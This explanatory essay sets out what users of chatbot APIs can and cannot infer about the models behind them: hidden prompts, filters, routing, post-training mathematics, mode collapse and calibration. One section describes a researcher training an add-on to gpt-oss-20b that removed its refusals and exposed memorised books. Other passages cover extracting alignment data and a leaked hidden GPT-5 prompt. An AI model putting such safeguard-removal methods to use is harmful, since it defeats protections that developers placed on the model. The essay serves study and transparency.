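# What Users of Chatbot APIs Can and Cannot Infer About the Base Model

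## What a chatbot API shows and what lies behind it

A chatbot API (application programming interface) is a service that lets a program send text to a large language model and receive text back. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell access to their models this way but keep the weights, the billions of numbers set during training, on their own servers. Callers can send prompts and read answers but cannot inspect the model, which researchers call black-box access. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) points out that outsiders have only this kind of access to proprietary models. People still use the answers to draw conclusions about what text a model was trained on, who built it, and whether the company has quietly replaced it.

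A user who asks Anthropic's Claude app for the lyrics of a recent pop song may get a refusal and an offer to describe the song instead. The model's training text may have contained no lyrics, or Anthropic may have trained the model to refuse, but one refusal in one app is not enough evidence to conclude either.

Before concluding that the model was trained to refuse, the user would have to rule out an instruction not to reproduce lyrics. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) found one in the text that Anthropic places before conversations in its apps (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*). The user would also have to rule out a separate program that blocks lyrics in the output. Microsoft's cloud service runs such a program by default, according to Microsoft's *Configure content filters*, so a model there could write out the whole song and the caller would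 still not receive it. The user would then need to know that the request reached the model named on the screen. The other conclusion, that the training text contained no lyrics, requires still more evidence, because a model can decline to recite lyrics stored in its weights, or can have been trained on lyrics without retaining them well enough to recite.

### Tokens, training and sampling

A language model works on tokens, pieces of text that are often a word or part of a word. The tokenizer, a fixed table that differs between models, splits the input into tokens. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes*, for example, Claude Haiku 5.5's tokenizer produces more tokens for the same text than Haiku 4.5's. Given the tokens so far, the network computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The server draws one using these probabilities, appends it and runs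 the network again until the answer ends.

Multiplying the probabilities of the successive tokens gives the probability of the whole answer. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes a model as a conditional distribution P(y | x), the probability of each possible output y given the prompt x. A caller who sends x gets one draw from that distribution. The same prompt may produce a refusal on one draw and an answer on the next, so a single reply is weak evidence of what the system usually does.

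Temperature, written T, sets how strongly sampling favours the most likely tokens. The server raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to one. If three candidate tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, these stay the same at T = 1 and become about 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the top token's probability approaches one. A related setting, top-p, keeps only the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

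Some APIs also return log-probabilities ("logprobs"), the logarithms of the token probabilities. A probability of 0.6 has a natural logarithm of about −0.51, and one of 0.1 about −2.30. With logprobs, a caller learns from one request what would otherwise take hundreds of draws to estimate. Logprobs also help to tell models apart. In *AdaptPrint*, Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) collected 50 answers from each of four small open models and had all four models score them. Each model generally gave the highest average log-probability per token to its own answers.

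The weights are set in two phases. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text, which produces the base model. A base model continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions of the same kind. Post-training then turns it into an assistant through reinforcement learning and training on example conversations and preferences between answers. Refusal training is the part of post-training that teaches the model to decline certain requests. Post-training produces the underlying model, the set of weights that generates the responses served under an API name. Because post-training changes the same weights that pretraining set, a caller cannot switch it off the way a developer can leave out an instruction.

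### The path of a request

The underlying model is one component of the deployed system, which also includes instructions, filters, routing rules and sampling settings. A request passes through these in roughly the order below, though providers differ in the details and some leave out a stage. Here, "caller" means the developer whose program sends the request.

| Stage | What the caller controls | What the caller sees | What may change without notice |
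|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | All of it | All of it | Nothing |
| Developer's system prompt | All of it | All of it (the developer's own customers usually see none) | Nothing for the developer; anything for the customers |
| Hidden instructions | Nothing | Nothing, unless the provider publishes them | All of it |
| Input filter | Sometimes the threshold | Usually an error or a category | The filter's rules and sensitivity |
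| Routing | The model name, sometimes a list of fallbacks | Usually the name of the model that answered | Where an alias points; how the router works |
| Underlying model | The choice among names on offer | None of the weights | The weights behind an alias; under a pinned name, nothing, if the provider keeps its word |
| Sampling | Temperature and top-p on some models | One draw, sometimes log-probabilities | The sampling logic |
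| Output filter | Sometimes the threshold | A stop code, or text that breaks off | The filter's rules and sensitivity |
| Returned text | Length and format | The text and some metadata | Small details of behaviour |

The first three rows make up what the model reads. A system prompt is a set of instructions placed before the user's message, such as "answer only questions about our products". The provider can also add instructions that even the developer does not see. *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt* (Willison, 2025) reports that in August 2025, GPT-5 gave the correct date through the API to a caller who had not supplied it. Hidden instructions from the provider are the likely reason.

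A filter is a separate program that checks inputs or outputs. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, filters prompts and completions for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and by default blocks anything of medium severity or above. Microsoft says Azure checks only prompts for jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's rules) and only completions for protected text. Customers can change the severity thresholds but need approval to turn the harm filters off. When a filter blocks something, the caller gets an HTTP 400 error or a completion with the finish reason "content_filter".

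Google's *Safety and content filters* describes these filters as a barrier that does not directly influence the model's behaviour, so a caller can learn nothing about the weights from a blocked prompt but may learn a little from a blocked completion. One of the finish reasons Google lists for its Gemini models is "RECITATION", which means the output may be reciting a source. A caller who gets that code has some evidence that the model had begun to reproduce existing text, which is nearly the opposite of what the user in the lyrics case inferred.

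Routing determines which weights receive the request. Often this just means mapping a name to a model. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* notes that "gpt-5.6" points to GPT-5.6 Sol. The name "chat-latest" points to whatever model ChatGPT currently uses, and OpenAI switched it to a different model in June, August and October 2026. Someone who ran the same test on "chat-latest" in May and in November therefore probably tested different models.

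Fallback is a more complicated kind of routing. When a safety classifier (a filter that sorts requests into allowed and disallowed) blocks a request to Claude Fable 5, the API can run the same request on another model, such as Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that the developer must ask for this and may name up to three substitutes. The response identifies the model that answered, and a marker in the content shows where one model took over from another. For about an hour afterwards, later requests in that conversation may go straight to the substitute. Those replies have no marker, but the model field and the usage record still show which model answered. A tester who saves only the text would therefore attribute Opus 4.8's answers to Fable 5.

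Outsiders have to take providers' promises about model weights largely on trust. Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that the weights stay fixed for the lifetime of a model ID, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them can change and occasionally cause minor differences in behaviour. OpenAI likewise describes its snapshots as a way to lock in a version, though its *GPT-6 Astra* lists only one snapshot, without a date. A model's behaviour can also change while its name stays the same. On September 25, 2026, three days after releasing GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed a bug in how images reached the two models, kept both names, and advised customers who use images to rerun their evaluations.

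Callers have also lost some control over sampling. In March 2025, Cai and colleagues reported that OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens, while Anthropic's returned none. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, returns no log-probabilities and accepts no custom temperature or top-p. Claude Haiku 5.5 can return an error when a request sets them. Providers can also alter sampling for their own purposes. On November 3, 2026, Anthropic announced that text from three models already in use carries a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. On one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be missing when the caller changes the temperature, which suggests that it is applied during sampling. Comparing outputs from before and after a provider changes sampling could reveal a statistical difference even if the weights were identical.

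Even the text the API returns is incomplete. Claude Fable 5 writes out its reasoning before it answers, but the API never shows that reasoning in raw form. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the caller gets an empty field by default but can request a readable summary.

### Three questions inside "which version is this?"

Someone who asks which version of a model is behind an API may want to know which weights generate the responses, which base model those weights came from, or how the system around them is configured. A test can answer one of these questions without answering the other two.

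Two API names can refer to the same underlying model. The instructions that Anthropic gives Claude in its apps describe Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 as sharing "the same underlying model". Fable 5 has safety classifiers that can decline requests, while Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to approved organisations, does not. If a classifier declines a prompt on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 answers it, the difference is in the configuration. A single name can also refer to different models over time, as with "chat-latest", where the weights change but the name stays the same.

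A chatbot's base model is the model it descends from, and a model ID need not disclose it. One base model can have many descendants. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, tested their method on five released models and 693 variants of them, of which 463 had further training and 230 were quantized (their weights were stored at lower numerical precision to save memory). Even a user who knew the base model for certain would therefore have many candidates for the weights actually running. Identifying the base model from outputs alone is also hard, and *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) notes that such black-box methods are less reliable than methods that examine the weights, because sampled outputs are noisier.

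Many papers use "base model" to mean the underlying model, or simply whichever released model they are studying. Hu and colleagues use it for the released model that its owner wants to protect, which can be a finished assistant. Microsoft's training exercise *Apply content filters to prevent the output of harmful content* tells students to "Deploy a base model" and then has them select GPT-4.1, which had already been through post-training. Li and colleagues use the clearer term "underlying LLM". A paper that reports identifying "the base model" behind a service may have identified only the product, so readers have to check how it defines the term before they take the result as a finding about pretraining.

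### The app, the API and the third-party host

The user in the lyrics case was in a consumer app, where the provider adds the most. Claude's apps start every conversation with a system prompt, and Anthropic's updates to it do not apply to the API. In *System prompts*, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, the version for some chats with web search turned off. Other chats use unpublished versions. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the apps also switch models by default when a classifier flags a request, and notify the user. On the API, the developer has to set up this switching. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including stored memories, files and search results, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch.

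Sending the lyrics request through the developer API with no system prompt would remove the app's instructions. If the song then appeared, the app's layers would probably be the cause of the refusal, though the user would need to repeat the request a few times because sampling varies the output. If the refusal persisted, it could still come from post-training, a filter or hidden instructions in the API.

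Users can also reach a developer API through another company. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer Claude models on their clouds, but the layers around the model are not identical to those on Anthropic's own API. When Anthropic introduced automatic fallback on its API, the feature was not available on Amazon Bedrock, Vertex AI or Microsoft Foundry. According to Li and colleagues, many smaller services wrap a large provider's API in their own product and do not name the model. Their users then reach the model through two companies' instructions and possibly two sets of filters.

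The developer of an open-weight model, such as Meta with Llama, publishes the weights, and any company with enough hardware can run them and sell access. This third-party host chooses the numerical precision, default sampling settings and filters. Microsoft applies its own harm filters by default to many of the models in its catalogue. A host also has a financial incentive to substitute a model that costs less to run. Cai and colleagues describe how a host could advertise Llama-3.1-405B but serve the much smaller 70B version or a quantized copy, or could reroute requests to another variant when demand is high. Customers can check for this by downloading the published weights, running them under known settings and comparing the outputs with the host's. They cannot do this with Claude or GPT-6, because only the companies that developed them and their cloud partners have the weights.

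## What fine-tuning changes in a base model and what it leaves

Post-training makes some of a base model's possible continuations of a prompt far more likely and others far less likely. A caller who sees only the post-trained model's outputs cannot simply work back to the base model, partly for mathematical reasons and partly because outsiders often do not know which training the developer used.

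### How training moves probability between answers

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer supplies prompts with example answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write the loss for one prompt as −log π(y*|x), where π(y*|x) is the probability that the model gives to the example answer y*. If each prompt has one example answer, the loss is lowest when that answer has probability one. When a prompt appears with several different answers, the loss is lowest when the model produces them in the same proportions as in the examples, so SFT trains the model to match how varied its examples are.

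Preference training starts from judgements about which of two answers is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer first uses these judgements to train a reward model, a second network that gives answer y to prompt x a score r(x, y). The language model then generates answers, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimization (DPO) aims at the same optimum but trains the language model on the comparisons without a reward model. For tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, developers can replace the reward model with an automatic check. *SAGE* (2026) summarises evidence that reinforcement learning with automatic checks mostly sharpens ways of reasoning that the model already had.

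Reward training often includes a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Without one, according to the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), training can collapse onto a narrow set of answers that exploit errors in the reward model. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(final(y|x)/base(y|x)) over the answers that the final model gives. It is zero when the two distributions match. Training then maximizes

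expected r(x, y) − b · KL(final ‖ base),

where b sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible solution is

final(y|x) = base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/b) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities for prompt x sum to one. So final(y|x) is proportional to base(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/b).

An appendix to *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives this in a few lines. Dividing the objective by b and collecting terms turns it into log Z(x) minus the KL divergence between the final model and the right-hand side of the formula. Z(x) does not depend on the final model, and a KL divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when the divergence is zero, which means the two sides are equal.

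When the penalty is weak, the exponential turns small differences in reward into large changes in the odds. If one answer scores 1 point more than another, training multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7 at b = 1 and by about 22,000 at b = 0.1. As b approaches zero, only the highest-scoring answers that the starting model could produce remain. (Many papers write β for b, but Dierking and colleagues use β for 1/b.) The starting model in the formula has often already been through SFT, in which case it is itself a fine-tuned version of the base model.

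### Why outputs alone cannot identify the base

A base model might answer a certain request 80% of the time and refuse it 20% of the time, with a reward that gives refusals 36 times the weight of answers. A second base model might answer and refuse equally often, with a reward that gives refusals 9 times the weight of answers.

| | First base | Second base |
|---|---|---|
| Answers before training | 80% | 50% |
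| Refusals before training | 20% | 50% |
| Weight on refusals, exp(reward gap/b) | 36 | 9 |
| Answers to refusals after weighting | 0.8 to 7.2 | 0.5 to 4.5 |
| Answers after training | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals after training | 90% | 90% |

A caller who measures 90% refusals cannot tell which base the developer started from. More requests would only measure the 90% more precisely.

The same construction works for whole distributions. Any other base model, base′, can replace the original if it has full support, meaning that it gives every possible answer a probability above zero. With the reward r′(x, y) = b · log(final(y|x)/base′(y|x)), base′ cancels in the formula and leaves exactly the final distribution that the caller observed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, gives the same rearrangement with an extra term that depends only on the prompt. The term makes no difference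 because it raises every answer's reward equally. Full support matters because no finite reward can bring back an answer with probability zero. Language models normally have it, since their output layer gives every token a nonzero probability. Even a caller with unlimited requests and exact log-probabilities could not tell which of a vast number of base and reward pairs was the real one.

But those pairs are not equally plausible. In the argument, the reward can assign a separate score to every answer to every prompt, and no developer trains on nearly that much information. In *Olmo 3*, an open model family whose developers released the training data, the 7-billion-parameter base model learned from 6 trillion tokens in its main pretraining phase. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) reports that post-training for its "Think" version used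 about 2.3 million SFT examples, 200,000 preference pairs and 105,000 reinforcement-learning prompts.

The distance between the base model and the fine-tuned model also matters. A model that refuses 90% of the time has a KL divergence of about 0.37 from the evenly split base and about 1.15 from the 80/20 base. Its divergence from a base that answered 99.99% of the time would be about 8, and the reward would have to weight refusals over answers by roughly 90,000 to 1. Someone who knew that the developer had trained lightly would have reason to doubt that the model came from this third base, but an API user usually does not know that.

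The formula also implies that two answers with equal reward keep their original ratio. If a base model uses one phrasing three times as often as another and both earn the same reward, the trained model will too. Reward probably doesn't distinguish between many details of wording and obscure fact, so these details give an outsider evidence about the base model. But all behaviours share the same weights, so training on one can change others. Dierking and colleagues used only multiple-choice items to train models towards one side of value questions, such as individualism against collectivism. The shift also appeared in free-form answers and in questions about work and family, two areas they had kept out of training.

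Not all reward training follows the formula. The reinforcement-learning stage of *Olmo 3* had no KL penalty, and *SAGE* lists several other methods that drop it. Without the penalty, the base model is only the starting point, and the result depends heavily on when training stops.

### text-davinci-002

In 2022, OpenAI's API offered davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, and text-davinci-002, which followed instructions, and it showed token probabilities for both. That November, a researcher writing as janus compared the two models in *Mysteries of mode collapse*, from the AI safety company Conjecture. "Mode collapse" means a model's outputs concentrate on a few of the many it could plausibly give.

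When asked "Are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 almost always said there was no one answer, in nearly the same words, even at temperature 1. It often gave individual tokens more than 99% probability, while davinci's replies varied widely. When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its probability fairly evenly with a slight peak at 42, while text-davinci-002 had a much sharper peak at 97. When a prompt described the roll of a fair die, text-davinci-002 again gave uneven probabilities, with the highest number most likely.

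janus also checked whether post-training had merely lowered the effective temperature, in which case raising the setting ought to restore the variety. At 1.4 little changed. At 1.9 the text broke down into word salad, yet up to that point it still followed the stock answer. When janus rewrote part of a reply and let the model continue, the new text often drifted back to the old ending, sometimes word for word.

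janus originally named RLHF as the cause in the title. OpenAI had said little about how it trained text-davinci-002, and many people assumed that all its instruction-following models used the method in its RLHF paper, although a side note on OpenAI's blog had said that the API versions used a "similar but slightly different" method. Several sources then told janus that text-davinci-002 had not gone through RLHF. janus removed RLHF from the title and added a correction at the top, apologizing for helping to spread the mistake.

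OpenAI soon disclosed in an index of its models that it had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised fine-tuning on demonstrations written by people and on model outputs that human raters had scored 7 out of 7. The next model, text-davinci-003, did go through RLHF with PPO, as Scale AI's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explained at the time. Scale AI shortened the older model's name to "davinci-002", which can now cause further confusion because OpenAI uses *davinci-002* for a different model, a replacement for the original GPT-3 base models.

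In early 2023 other researchers at Conjecture compared the models directly. The peak at 97 did not appear in text-davinci-003, the one that had actually gone through RLHF. Across several prompts, the base model's next-token probabilities were not consistently the most spread out. The researchers also reran a story prompt on which janus had found that text-davinci-002 kept making the narrator walk out. The old davinci did this too, in six of ten completions at a low temperature, so the behavior was poor evidence of any effect of post-training.

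The comparison first used davinci as the base, until readers pointed out that both later models descended from code-davinci-002. Most of the results held with code-davinci-002 as the base, but the one in which the base had looked least varied became weaker. Another reader objected that the spread of next-token probabilities is the wrong thing to measure, since a model can vary its wording at every step and still end every story the same way. In that reader's experience, text-davinci-003 was the more stereotyped of the two later models, at least for poetry.

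janus was right about the behaviour. text-davinci-002 did give unusually narrow answers to many prompts, and anyone with API access could check the probabilities. The cause was wrong, and nothing in the outputs could have settled it. Even OpenAI's disclosure left part of the question open. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, said that the highly rated outputs came from a mix of earlier trained models, and if some of those had been through RLHF, supervised training could have copied habits that RLHF had produced.

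### Variety

Researchers can now run the comparison on open models, where both the base and fine-tuned weights are available. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, first showed that the tendency to favor certain "random" numbers was not limited to text-davinci-002. They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random integer from 1 to 100 and got 42 in 78% of calls. For 1 to 10, they got 7 in 97% of calls.

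They then gave three base models and their instruction-tuned versions five target distributions to sample from, such as a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. They scored the results by total variation distance, which is 0 when the sampled frequencies match the target and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The average distance rose from 0.19 to 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B, from 0.20 to 0.45 for Mistral-7B and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. Public descriptions of Mistral's model mention SFT but not RLHF, so the kind of narrowing janus saw can happen without RLHF. Additional training alone does not explain the increase, because Qwen2.5-Coder, which continued from the same Qwen base on trillions of tokens of non-instruction data, scored 0.17. The base models were not reliable samplers either, and all three failed on both of the five-way targets.

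A model can give a narrow set of replies and still contain accurate information about the alternatives. When Jang and colleagues asked GPT-4o to state the target distribution in a single reply instead of drawing from it, the average distance from the target fell from 0.52 to 0.03. An outsider who sends the same question many times and counts the answers may therefore learn little about how much probability the base model gave to each.

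To find which training stages make a model's answers less varied, Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 answers per prompt from each stage of *Olmo 3* on 15 tasks and measured how far apart the answers were in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's diversity.

| Version | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Diversity kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
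| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | Not used | Not used | −7 | 93% |

Think and Instruct were trained with the same sequence of methods but on different data. Think's supervised examples came from only two teacher models, which probably explains its early collapse in diversity. Instruct started from the narrowed Think model and regained some diversity from a broader mix of examples. RL-Zero's figure is surprising because its reinforcement learning had no KL penalty. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) found that without the penalty, diversity keeps declining during training, so RL-Zero may have stopped training early enough to preserve diversity.

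Some of the lost diversity comes only from removing mistakes. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) points out that moving probability from wrong answers to right ones reduces the overall spread even if the right answers stay as varied as before. In *Olmo 3*, this share depended on the task. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, about 83% of the drop remained on an instruction-following test, compared with 38% on a set of Python problems. In creative writing, the effective number of distinct stories per prompt fell from 6.9 to about 2.6, although an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

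### Confidence, views and manner

A model is calibrated if the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, tested this on open-ended questions. They sampled many answers to each question, grouped those with the same meaning ("Paris", "It's Paris") and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, without writing out their reasoning first. They propose that this is because miscalibration raises the pretraining loss. A model that is 70% confident on questions where it is right 60% of the time could lower its loss by shifting some probability to other answers, and pretraining tends to make such easy improvements.

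Instruction tuning with reinforcement learning worsened this calibration. Supervised training can worsen it too. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) found that instruction tuning made open models overconfident on a multiple-choice test, whichever dataset the developers used. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compared six base models with their tuned versions. Tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average, but it also raised calibration error, the typical gap between confidence and accuracy, by 13.1 points. Putting the question in the model's chat format added another 2.7 points to the calibration error.

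One reason may be how developers score their models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) notes that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so guessing is always the better strategy. Whatever the reason, the probabilities an API reports are a poor guide to how sure the base model was.

Post-training also shifts the views a model expresses and how readily it drops them when asked. Dierking and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini, a Llama 3.1 model and a Gemma 4 model towards one side of each value question. The trained side soon dominated the answers to neutral prompts. With more training, the models also became worse at arguing the opposite side on request, which usually coincided with a failure to recognise which answer belonged to which side. Further training on recognition alone restored much of the lost ability and left most of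 the default view in place. So if a chatbot cannot argue a viewpoint convincingly, post-training may be the cause, and the base model may have had no trouble arguing it.

The assistant manner also comes from post-training, and RLHF can make a model more likely to agree with the user. Refusal training directly targets whether a model answers at all.

### What carries over from pretraining

Post-training normally leaves the architecture (the number, size and arrangement of the layers) unchanged, and the tokenizer changes only by a few extra tokens that mark conversation turns. Jang and colleagues subtracted a base model's weights from its tuned version's and added the difference back in varying amounts, which works only if the two networks have the same shape. On Qwen2.5, the distance from the target distributions grew steadily with the amount they added.

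Fine-tuning also leaves much of the model's internal machinery intact. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) studied "backup" components, which become active when an experimenter disables other parts of the network. In four model families, the same components took over in both the base and instruction-tuned models, though tuning made some of them respond more sharply.

The idea that post-training adds little knowledge got its name in 2023, when Zhou and colleagues proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis". It held that pretraining supplies nearly everything a model knows and can do, and that later training mostly sets the format of its replies. Their main evidence was that 1,000 examples could turn a base model into a good assistant. Critics argued in 2024 and 2025 that post-training must change more than format, because performance on many tasks keeps improving as the number of examples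 grows well beyond a handful.

Part of that dispute was about words such as "knowledge". *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) replaced them with the length of the shortest program that reaches a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. This length can at least be bounded. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or changes to the weights, all compressed. If a very short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model.

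Without an added program, the pretrained models tested solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of school mathematics problems. A program of 4,358 bits, about half a kilobyte, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's score to 72.2%. Reaching the best score could take a far longer program, up to about 6 gigabytes for the smaller SmolLM3, which partly explains what the critics had seen. After post-training, short programs were enough for near-best scores. The best scores also rose, from 58.4% to 82.8% for SmolLM3 on the mathematics problems, though its post-training had included training data for that test.

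Karouzos and colleagues found similar results with *Olmo 3*. Every version, including the base, solved 94–97% of problems of the same kind at least once in 16 attempts. On a single attempt, the base solved 56% and Think solved 93%. On these problems, post-training mostly made the model reliable at something it could already do.

"Superficial" is still a misleading word for what happens inside the network. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) compared six base models with their post-trained versions, using probes, which are simple classifiers that try to read a property off a network's internal states. The probes did well at identifying whether a person or an AI had written a German text, but the models' own answers were poor, and post-training made them worse on average. The probes could also tell almost perfectly, in every model, whether a statement containing a negation was true.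 Several base models failed to use this information in their answers, and post-training fixed that.

Post-training changed how the model turned the information into an answer, but the information was there both before and after. In the two models with checkpoints from each training stage, the change in the authorship answers came from weights in the early layers, whereas one would expect a change in style alone to be confined to the last layers. An API caller therefore cannot infer from a wrong answer that the base model lacked the information, or from a right answer that the base model would have given it.

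Models can also memorize new text during post-training. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that open models readily reproduce material from their supervised and reinforcement-learning stages. A passage that a chatbot recites may therefore not have come from pretraining.

### Recovering base-like behaviour from chat weights

If post-training leaves most of the base model intact, someone who has the weights may be able to undo much of that training. In August 2025 Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, tried this with gpt-oss-20b, a reasoning model whose weights OpenAI had just released. Prompting alone had not worked, according to VentureBeat's *This researcher turned OpenAI's open weights model gpt-oss-20b* (2025), so Morris trained a small add-on, equal to about 0.3% of the model's parameters, on ordinary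 web documents. The modified model continued text freely, no longer reasoned step by step by default, and answered requests that the original refused. It also reproduced passages from three of the six books Morris tried, so some memorized text had survived OpenAI's post-training.

Morris claimed to have recovered only the base model's distribution "with some error", not the original base weights. Outsiders could not measure that error because OpenAI had released only the post-trained version. Some assistant behaviour remained, and a prompt formatted as a conversation could still produce polite chatbot replies. Some of the base-like behaviour may have come from the new web documents, although the small size of the change suggests that most of it was already in the weights. The method requires changing the weights, so someone with only API access cannot use it.

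## Instructions the user does not see

A provider can change a chatbot's answers without any training by adding text to the model's input. In the notation P(y | x), x is everything the underlying model receives before it answers, and the caller may have written only a small part of it.

The server joins the system prompt, the earlier turns and the user's message into one sequence of tokens, with markers that show where each part begins and who wrote it. This format is called a chat template, and developers of open-weight models publish it with the weights. Anything the provider inserts goes through the same network as the user's words, and the answer doesn't show which part of the input led to it. A habit or refusal that comes from a hidden sentence can therefore look exactly like one that comes from training.

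### Where providers add text

Some providers add a default system prompt only when the caller sends none. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) found a likely example through billing on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many companies' models. Providers charge by the input token, so added text usually raises the cost of a request. One host of the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 charged for 19 more input tokens than other hosts did for the same message. When Parikh added a one-line system prompt, the surplus fell to 1 token, which suggests that the caller's prompt had replaced the host's. A developer who tests such an endpoint without a system prompt and then launches a product with one has tested a different configuration from the one launched.

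A fixed prefix stays in place whatever the caller sends, so callers cannot compare the model's answers with and without it. Mistral's own endpoint for Mistral Small 3.2 billed 12 more tokens than other hosts of that model, and one endpoint for DeepSeek V4 Flash billed 79 more. Neither difference changed when Parikh sent a system prompt or a longer message.

Providers also add blocks of instructions when a tool or feature is on. For example, Anthropic's apps use different prompts for chats with and without web search. Switching on a feature can therefore change answers to unrelated questions.

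Reminders attached to single messages are harder to notice. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), a Korean documentation page that gives the prompt in English, lists six reminders and warnings that Anthropic may send to Claude "when a classifier fires or another condition is met". They include an ethics_reminder, a cyber_warning and an ip_reminder, which, judging by its name, is probably about intellectual property. The prompt explains only the long_conversation_reminder, which Anthropic adds to the user's message to help Claude follow its instructions in a long chat. Because users can type text that looks like a reminder, the prompt states that genuine ones never loosen Claude's restrictions.

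A reminder may leave no trace in the response, unlike a blocked request or a fallback, because the same model still answers. A user might word a question in two ways, only one of which sets off the classifier. The two answers may then differ because of the reminder, but the user would probably conclude that the model itself is sensitive to wording.

### The date test on GPT-5

In August 2025, Willison sent GPT-5 only the words "current date" through OpenAI's API, and it replied with the correct date. A model's weights stay fixed after training and cannot contain today's date, so something else must have supplied it. When Willison sent the question again with the system prompt "speak french", GPT-5 gave the same date in French.

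In the second request, GPT-5 followed Willison's instruction and still had the date, so it must have received both together. This rules out the simplest explanation, that the caller's prompt replaces a default one. Willison presumed that the added text was part of OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, in which OpenAI's instructions take precedence over developers'.

Another user, Tommy Hughes, published what appeared to be the full hidden text. It included the date, a description of the model as an assistant accessed through an API, and a warning that code might have to parse the model's output. It also set a default "oververbosity" of 3 on a scale from 1 to 10, which developers and users could override, and ended with the unexplained line "Juice: 64". OpenAI had not documented any of this. Willison could not confirm the text but suspected that it was accurate, and the unusual word "oververbosity"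 also appears in a similar prompt that leaked from ChatGPT. When Willison asked GPT-5 for its oververbosity setting, it answered about 3 out of 10. This is some evidence that the text is accurate, because his question did not contain the number, but a model that tends to give short answers might have given a low number without seeing the setting.

If the text of the prompt is genuine, one line of it partly determines how long GPT-5's answers are. Researchers who compared the length of GPT-5's answers with another model's would have measured the effect of that line together with the effects of training. Willison asked OpenAI to document the prompt, saying that API users should know everything that goes into the model.

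### What the bills show

In October 2026 Parikh asked every model then available from a panel of 94 "What is today's date?" through OpenRouter, without a system prompt. Parikh was billed for 12 input tokens on GPT-4o, which covers the question and a few formatting markers, and for far more on several other models.

| Model | Input tokens billed | More than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 1,247 | 1,235 |
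| Palmyra X5 | 243 | 231 |
| Grok 4.5 and 4.6 | 211 | 199 |
| MiniMax M3 | 181 | 169 |
| Kimi K3 | 90 to 93 | 78 to 81 |

The last column is only approximate because these models have different tokenizers, but no ordinary tokenizer turns a four-word question into more than a thousand tokens. Grok 4.7 also had the same number of extra tokens on every message Parikh sent. From the second call on, 1,152 of the input tokens came from a cache, a store of text that the server has already processed. Caching works only if the text is identical each time, so Grok 4.7 almost certainly received a long fixed prefix. If the prefix is ordinary English prose, it is roughly 900 words long, but Parikh could not see its contents.

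Because every request went through OpenRouter, Parikh could not use the bills to separate prefix text added by OpenRouter from prefix text added by the company behind the model. There is some evidence that xAI, which makes Grok, adds text itself. According to a copy of xAI's *consumption and rate limits* on another company's site, xAI's endpoints automatically add "pre-defined tokens" to help process requests. The copy is older than Grok 4.7 and does not give the number of tokens or their content.

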